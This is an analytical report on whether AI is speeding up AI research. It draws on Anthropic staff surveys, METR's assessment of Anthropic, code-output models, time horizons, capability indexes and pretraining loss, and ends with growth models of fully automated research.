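Surveys are cheap to run and can cover a researcher's whole output. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects respondents would have worked on without AI, so if they followed it, their answers should exclude most tasks they took on only because they had AI. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys instead think of the tasks they do now that they have AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than fourfold.

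Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document on the model's abilities and risks that accompanied its release, describes an earlier survey of 16 employees. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. A few very high estimates raised the mean to 152%.

Anthropic also asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could, with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It relied heavily on their answers when it judged the risk from automated research to be very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, criticises this use of the survey. The sample was small, and the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer.

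The survey's framing also favoured a reassuring answer. Anthropic told employees at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and it put the key question in a table of capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Five employees at first gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted them individually to clarify what they meant. One of them never directly answered the question afterwards, and METR pointed out that Anthropic's original report counted the missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report.

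Most of these criticisms concern a question about replacing researchers rather than speeding them up. They also suggest that the survey's framing may have led staff to understate what the model could do, whereas developers in the 2025 trial overstated how much AI helped. Because errors can run in either direction, no standard discount will correct every staff survey, although small samples and poor self-knowledge affect them all.

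METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and tried to ask better questions by separating the speed of people's work from its value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in value was only 1.4-fold to twofold, depending on the wording. On one of the value questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027.

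Even these answers may be too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, though they could also have overcorrected for it. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may not represent technical workers in general. For AI companies, METR recommends larger surveys that ask managers about value, since they may judge an employee's output more soberly than the employee does.

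### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic also has a more objective measure than its staff's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, it merged eight times as much code per contributor per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate by how much.

In Kwa's simplest model, output is the amount of code multiplied by the amount of other work, each raised to the power of its share of researchers' time before AI. If coding took half the time and the amount of other work stays the same, output grows with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code yields about 2.8 times the output. The 50% share is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. The result depends heavily on this share. If it were one third, eight times the code would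 double output, and if it were a quarter, output would rise only 1.7-fold.

A gain of 2.8 seems to break the rule that output can at most double when half of the work is coding. The rule already assumes that researchers shift their time to whatever now limits them, so that shift alone can't explain the gain. If every result needs fixed amounts of code and of other work, faster coding helps only when researchers spend the freed hours on the other work. To more than double their output, they must also be able to replace some of that work with code. For example, a researcher might run fifty quick experiments instead of thinking for a week about which five to run.

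Economists express how easily one input can replace another as the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without the other. Researchers who used their time well would then never write more than twice as much code as before, because they couldn't use it. Kwa concludes from the eightfold rise that code must be able to replace other work to some extent, and calculates what different values of σ would imply:

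| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up of coding per hour | Share of time spent coding with AI | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The gain in output barely changes from row to row. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers will spend less time on it, and only an enormous speed-up could produce eight times as much code. That speed-up would free nearly all their coding time for other work. If code is a good replacement, they will spend most of the day on it, and a much smaller speed-up would explain the same increase. Kwa rules out the top row because it implies that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which is hard to believe. Data on how they divide their time would narrow σ further.

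The elasticity (σ) matters much more for future progress. By Kwa's formula, if coding became instant, output would double at σ = 0, quadruple at σ = 0.5, and grow without limit at σ = 1 or above.

The weaker part of the analysis is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Using a middle value of 1.83, Kwa estimates a gain of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the eightfold rise, because AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was only 2.5 times the old level. But code could become more bloated as people stop reading it.

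Some of the new code may also come from tasks that barely help research. Coding with AI can be fun, so people may do more of it than their research needs. The eightfold figure also covers everyone at Anthropic who contributes code. If the increase came mostly from people who build products, research would have gained less.

Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone speed up researchers by a factor of about 2.5. Help with other work would add to this. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as productive, the simple model's estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Nate Rush, a METR colleague who co-wrote the 2025 trial, agrees that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single number. Rush suggests that after allowing for wordy and low-value code, the real increase might be closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. Kwa's simple model would then give a speed-up of about 1.6.

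A speedup range of roughly 1.5x to 2.5x for the first half of 2026 fits both views and overlaps with METR's survey. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is harder to reconcile with the other estimates, but it could be right if AI also helped a lot with work other than coding. The speedup is probably higher now, since the share of research work that Claude leads at Anthropic rose sharply between March and August.

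Companies can also shift people and AI systems towards whatever is slowing the work. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Anthropic expects human code review to become a bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and already has Claude do part of the reviewing. In a retrospective test, its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

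Until such a bottleneck clears, a laboratory can speed up much less than its staff do. If ten researchers each work four times as fast but all need the same manager's approval before a large experiment, those experiments will start no faster than the manager can approve them.

AI progress also depends on computing power, which faster researchers don't supply. Kwa uses this to explain why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the company's pace of progress, even if its researchers were working more than twice as fast. A rough formula from the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt implies that progress is only about 1.8 times as fast when researchers work 2.8 times as fast, and that they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double it.

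## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

The main measures of the pace of AI progress, rather than of researchers' speed, are time horizons, capabilities indexes and pretraining loss. Progress on all three has sped up since 2023, but at different times. The timing helps to identify the cause, because any speedup that came before AI gave researchers much help must have come from something else.

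### Time horizons

METR estimates an AI system's time horizon by giving it a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finding out how long skilled people need for the same tasks. Systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this decline and finds the task length at which the system would succeed half the time. A system with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes, but it fails half of such tasks. The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours for a 50% success rate and one hour for 80%.

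METR had put the long-run doubling time at about seven months, but its updated estimate for recent models fell to about 3.5 months (*METR Time Horizons*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) put it at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

Time horizons now double about twice as often as they did over the long run. The speed-up seems to have happened in 2024 and 2025, because the earlier of the two recent estimates describes models from those years and is almost equal to the later one. There is no clear sign of a further speed-up in 2026, but METR changed its tasks between the two estimates, so a modest one could have gone unnoticed.

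The estimates for the best systems are also imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR explains that the task set contained few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those would take people. A system's horizon is hard to estimate precisely once it can do nearly every task in the set. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent pace, horizons would take more than a year to grow from the bottom of that range to the top.

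METR's November update added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. They did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

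Horizons in everyday work may be far shorter than the benchmark suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

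Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do in a real job. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI is improving, because the tasks inside a company aren't fixed. If employees give models harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate may barely rise.

### Capabilities indexes

A single benchmark is a poor measure of long-term progress. An easy benchmark can't tell new models apart once they all get nearly everything right, and neither can a hard one until models can answer some of it. A capabilities index addresses this by combining many benchmarks on one scale. The best known, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses 37.

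The method, item response theory, comes from the statistics of exams. In the version that Epoch AI used for a separate mathematics index, the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)). *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Analysts estimate all these numbers together, which lets them compare models that took different tests.

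The scale is arbitrary, like that of an IQ test. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A rise from 150 to 155 may not take the same improvement as a rise from 130 to 135, so a bend in the trend could partly come from the scale.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up at all. It used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date, to the early data for each measure. It checked each curve's predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than checking which curve best fits past data, since a flexible curve can fit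 almost any data.

Progress on three of the four measures had clearly sped up, rather than following a single straight line from 2023 onward. Overall, two straight lines fit those three measures best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate.

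WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line fit its data best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a bend harder to detect.

This acceleration came too early for AI to be its main cause. Epoch AI links it to the release of reasoning models in 2024, when Anthropic's engineers were still merging no more code per day than in 2021. Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, dates it to at least 18 months before AI coding tools began to help researchers. Companies had found a new way to improve models by training them with rewards for correct answers and letting them compute for longer on each question.

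The public frontier then seems to have advanced at a steady pace. Epoch AI scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 in March 2025, GPT-5 at 150.0 in August and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6 in March 2026, a gain of about 15 points a year in both periods. Each score is uncertain by roughly two or three points, so a moderate change in pace could have gone undetected, but there is no sign in these scores of a second acceleration by early 2026.

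### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, in a huge collection of writing and code. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The higher these probabilities are, the lower the loss.

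In November 2026, OpenAI published its own record of its models' loss. The accompanying post by its chief scientist, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), argues that progress in prediction is central to progress in AI because most AI methods use the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses were calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and the later model about 47%.

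Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models in the record. OpenAI had measured the loss of each model on the same text, which was taken from its own code and kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss usually takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

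The ratio of seven is less dramatic than it sounds because the earlier period was unusually flat. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than three years' worth of progress at the earlier period's average pace, then hardly changed for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning. After that, any return to better pretraining would have looked like a sharp acceleration.

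Some of the bend may also come from how loss was measured. Toby Ord suspects so, Mowshowitz doubts it, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little text to test on. Models can also split text into tokens differently, which changes the loss even if ability stays the same. Data from a second company would help, and Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

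That omission explains why loss stood still while time horizons and capabilities indexes were speeding up. The 2024 and 2026 accelerations were therefore probably separate, the first in reasoning and the second at least partly in pretraining. We can't identify the cause of the second from the loss record alone, because a bigger model, cleaner data or a better design would each lower loss, whether people or AI systems did the work. Pachocki wrote that an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so he apparently doesn't think it has happened yet.

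### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Finding out what AI contributes requires access to a company's internal information. METR had such access for its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

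METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and usually a way to check the answer. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time, one before and one after a turning point, and divide the second slope by the first. METR got a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that ratio, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

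The interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for all of the analyst's choices. Other choices gave ratios from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations for that drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so including competitors' scores distorts the comparison.

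Both figures could also be right, since one company can speed up more than its industry. Todd pointed out in spring 2026 that Anthropic had been behind on the index and might have been catching up. The safer number for forecasting AI progress in general is therefore 1.4.

METR had evidence beyond these scores, including the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is a modest reason to trust its judgment, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

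### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

Anthropic was already adding chips and people before October 2025, and that growth helped to produce the old pace of progress. Chips or people could therefore explain the faster pace only if Anthropic had started adding them at a faster rate. METR, which had data on both, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the hidden parts, assumes that the human workforce kept growing at roughly its old rate. That leaves AI's help as the leading candidate, along with new methods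 that people would have found anyway.

Outsiders can't check how METR got from there to 80%, because Cotra reports that Anthropic redacted the reasons. They can check whether AI's help was plausibly large enough. Cotra does this by working backwards from a doubling of overall progress:

1. Progress comes from training compute and from better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times.
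2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, methods improve with the square root of labour. Labour must then rise by the square of two to three, or about four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months at the new pace the necessary speed-up is higher still. Cotra's guess is about tenfold.

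Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from internal models, which fits. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the better evidence for the first half of 2026 pointed to researchers working only about 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast. They may have sped up a lot since then, as Claude took the lead on more of their work. Even so, the gap is a reason to look for other causes as well.

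*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) proposes that the missing contributor is computing power for experiments. This is distinct from training compute, where METR ruled out faster growth. If AI lets researchers produce ideas and code faster, their company has a strong reason to give them more chips to test those ideas. One researcher METR interviewed described being able to "spam 10 ideas" to see what works.

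Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. If AI doubles researchers' effective labour and the company also doubles experiment compute, progress doubles, and 55% of the gain is attributed to labour. Applied to METR's 80%, this split attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute. The formula also narrows the gap in Cotra's calculation. For methods to improve two to three times as fast, researchers would need to work only two to three times as fast, as long as experiment compute grew by the same factor.

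However, Tadepalli inferred what a sensible company would do, without figures on what Anthropic did. Extra chips may also cost more as a company buys more of them or diverts them from paying customers. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of additional computing power rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling.

The two estimates also measure somewhat different things. If Anthropic ran more experiments only because AI had made them worth running, then without AI neither the extra labour nor the extra experiments would have existed, and METR could be right that 80% of the acceleration would disappear. Tadepalli's 44% is closer to what AI would have achieved if the supply of chips for experiments had stayed on its earlier trend. The second measure matters more to anyone who expects AI to speed up a field where it is hard to run more experiments.

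### Other explanations

The acceleration might have been a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's index in two months. Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as big. A company can bring future progress forward by training one very large model, but it can't make its models five times bigger every few months. Todd proposed watching whether the next releases were also above the trend.

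Later models make a single jump less likely, because the scores of unreleased models in METR's report don't fit a step up at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace. Mowshowitz says one could still argue for that explanation from public models alone. A jump could also account for only part of the rise. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the data quite well. The chart has so few models that it is hard to say whether this description is better than METR's.

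A new training method is another possible cause, and it is the best explanation for the acceleration of 2024. Popst argues that companies were rapidly expanding methods that had started from a very low base, and that such growth must slow once the methods become expensive. This argument applies less to METR's result, because METR's baseline begins in March 2024 and so already includes most of the gains from the first reasoning models. Reinforcement learning or pretraining would have had to deliver another boost to explain a further doubling. That may have happened to some extent. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) attributes some of the recent speed-up to AI progress having become easier, for instance through reinforcement learning. One year of data is too short to show whether such a boost is already fading.

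Companies might also be getting better at raising benchmark scores rather than at building capable models. The WeirdML result supports this concern, since progress had not sped up on a test that companies were probably not training for. Anthropic's index relies mostly on private benchmarks, which outsiders can't inspect for this problem. The fall in OpenAI's loss is partial evidence against this explanation, because a model can't easily learn to predict unseen code by training on benchmark questions. But that evidence comes from a different company and has its own measurement problems.

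The objection that the results cover only well-specified tasks is harder to answer, and METR includes this limit in its conclusion. Epoch AI's three accelerating measures also depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model automatically. These checks can overstate success. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Models could be improving twice as fast at tasks with a clear score without improving twice as fast at choosing research directions or other work where success is slow or hard to confirm.

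An index can understate progress as well as exaggerate it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an unreleased Anthropic model that was only 1.5 points ahead on the internal index, or about one month of progress. On a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. A company may build such a model for research, and its effect on the pace of progress would show up in the index only later, through the models it helps create.

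### Anthropic's own threshold

The threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy is, in short, a doubling of the earlier pace of progress, plausibly caused by AI. The company can meet it by observing such a doubling or just by expecting one.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, but by less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR also read a less definite private version of the report. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

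In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which the policy treats as an early warning.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The announcement is therefore mainly evidence of what Anthropic expects, so it adds little to METR's case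 that the pace had already doubled.

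## When would AI improving AI make progress accelerate?

AI can speed up AI research a great deal without making progress accelerate for long. Better AI does research faster, but each improvement it finds leaves fewer easy ones to find. Progress accelerates only if the first effect outweighs the second. To compare them, researchers usually adapt the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of growth in whole economies.

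### The standard model

The model has two quantities. The first, *A*, is the quality of AI software, which covers everything that makes AI better apart from more or faster chips. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by the computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. If that falls by half, *A* has doubled. The second quantity, *E*, is the amount of research labour. Software quality then rises at this speed:

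d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. Doubling *E* multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, it increases the speed by only 41%, because researchers duplicate each other's work or slow each other down.

The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Each time software quality doubles, the percentage growth that the same team can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β, so it halves if β is 1.

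While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies hire. If λ and β are both 1, a company must double its research staff every time software quality doubles to keep quality growing at the same percentage rate. With a fixed staff, quality would grow linearly.

Automation lets a company add research labour without hiring. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed supply of chips, and better software lets each system run on half the computing power, the company can run twice as many of them, so *E* doubles whenever *A* doubles. With each doubling, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the increased difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio called the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, and ask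 whether it exceeds 1.

When better software makes AI cheaper to run, it is easy to work out how much labour it adds, but this is harder when the software makes AI smarter, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that research labour still rises in proportion to *A*, and call this assumption "potentially questionable".

### Working through nine doublings

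Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly fully automated research could accelerate. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, and assume software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, which is about its recent pace. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The table compares their case with two others that start at the same pace.

| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = β | λ = 0.8, β = 1 |
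|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (*r*) | 1.39 | 1 | 0.8 |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 7.8 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine doublings | about 17 months | 40.5 months | about 75 months |

After nine doublings, the software is 512 times as good in every column. In the first column, progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. In the last column, progress is less than a third as fast as at the start.

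*r* determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. If both exponents in the first column were half as large, *r* would still be 1.39, but progress would take about 32 months, rather than 17, to become ten times as fast.

All the times in the table are also proportional to the length of the first doubling, which Chan and colleagues based on a pace that human researchers achieved. Full automation could make that doubling much shorter. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million, assuming that expert-level systems need about as much computing power as today's.

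If this new workforce made progress ten times as fast from the first day, even the slowing case would complete its nine doublings in 7.5 months, well before the accelerating case would without such a jump. For forecasts of the next few years, the size of this jump therefore matters as much as whether *r* exceeds 1. Ord similarly argues that a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous because it would deliver a decade of progress each year, even if the shape of the curve didn't change. The size of the jump would depend partly on whether millions of AI researchers could get enough computing power for their experiments.

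### What is the value of *r*?

Researchers can estimate *r* from the past, because the research workforce has already grown many times over. If software quality eventually doubles when the workforce doubles, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples, *r* is 2.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They gathered estimates of how long AI software took to double in efficiency. The estimates were about 16 months for training image-recognition systems, four to six months for translation, and about eight months for training language models (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, but part of that came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. They settled on a doubling time of about six months for both training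 and running language models. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than the research effort behind it had grown, which would put *r* above 1.

Their choice of six months instead of 4.5 would also lengthen the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' example to about 23. AI software may improve more slowly if the field moves to a different kind of system. Eth and Davidson cite a study of algorithms in general, in which nearly half of the algorithm families had barely become more efficient over several decades.

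The values in Chan and colleagues' example are averages of estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, and compared this with existing estimates of how fast the field's software had improved. Their central estimates of *r* ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest was for language models, with a 90% credible interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both extended below 1, so the data can't rule out that automated research would slow down in those fields.

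Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, not a year-by-year record, which makes it hard to estimate λ and β separately. Some of the results imply that λ is above 1, meaning that twice as many researchers would make progress more than twice as fast, which they consider unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than either exponent alone. If so, the 17-month figure depends on the weakest part of their analysis, the difference between the exponents.

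Ho and Whitfill got a lower estimate of *r*, about 0.96, when they used OpenAI's own growth instead of paper counts. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. The estimate gives computing power two thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending.

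This result also has a clear weakness, since OpenAI benefits from other people's ideas. Ho and Whitfill think university research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, including it would lower the estimated growth in research effort behind the same software progress, which would raise *r*.

### Reasons to doubt the estimates

The estimates may be too high because computing power grew throughout the period they cover. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are worth much more on large training runs than on small ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the efficiency of pretraining methods rose about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Part of what looks like software progress may therefore have depended on larger training runs.

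In an extreme version of this problem, better algorithms help only until a company is making full use of its chips. Suppose that, with the company's current chips, software improvements stop helping at a quality of 100. Raising quality from 10 to 100 would make its models ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 would add nothing until the company bought more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the problem may be milder in practice. Researchers may have focused on methods that work well at large scale because they expected more chips every year. If the supply of chips were fixed, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs.

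Other omissions could make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out progress after pretraining, such as better use of tools. They also treat smarter AI as equivalent to having more researchers of the same quality. A thousand mediocre researchers may never produce what one brilliant researcher can, so an increase in ability could be worth more than these estimates assume. However, Ho and Whitfill point out that if research had to produce intelligence rather than efficiency, measured progress might have been much slower, which would lower *r*.

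The model may also fail when research effort grows very quickly. Economists tested it on economies in which both research effort and productivity grew by a few percent a year, and forecasters now apply it to workforces that could grow a thousandfold. It implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress almost instantly. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of a star researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

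Returns to AI labour may also diminish faster than returns to human labour. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to make a small language model, NanoGPT, train faster. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Early gains by human contributors cost more, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but their returns fell more slowly. If other research works this way, running more copies of the same system would help less than estimates of λ from human researchers suggest.

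The estimates make it plausible that fully automated research would accelerate, but they don't establish it. They also rest on the optimistic assumption that a shortage of computing power would not hold the research back. Ho and Whitfill calculate that one simple correction for this would cut every estimate by two thirds and put them all below 1. It is unsettled whether such a correction is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers from two versions of their analysis in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

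### How close is today's research to the threshold?

The condition *r* > 1 applies to fully automated research, but people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also covers partial automation. AI progress can sustain its own acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

1. the returns to research effort, *r*
2. how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI
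3. how strongly AI capability responds to better software

If AI did all the research and labour grew in proportion to software quality, the second and third numbers would multiply to 1, and the condition would again be *r* > 1. When AI does only part of the work, a given improvement in software adds less research effort, so *r* has to be higher for progress to accelerate.

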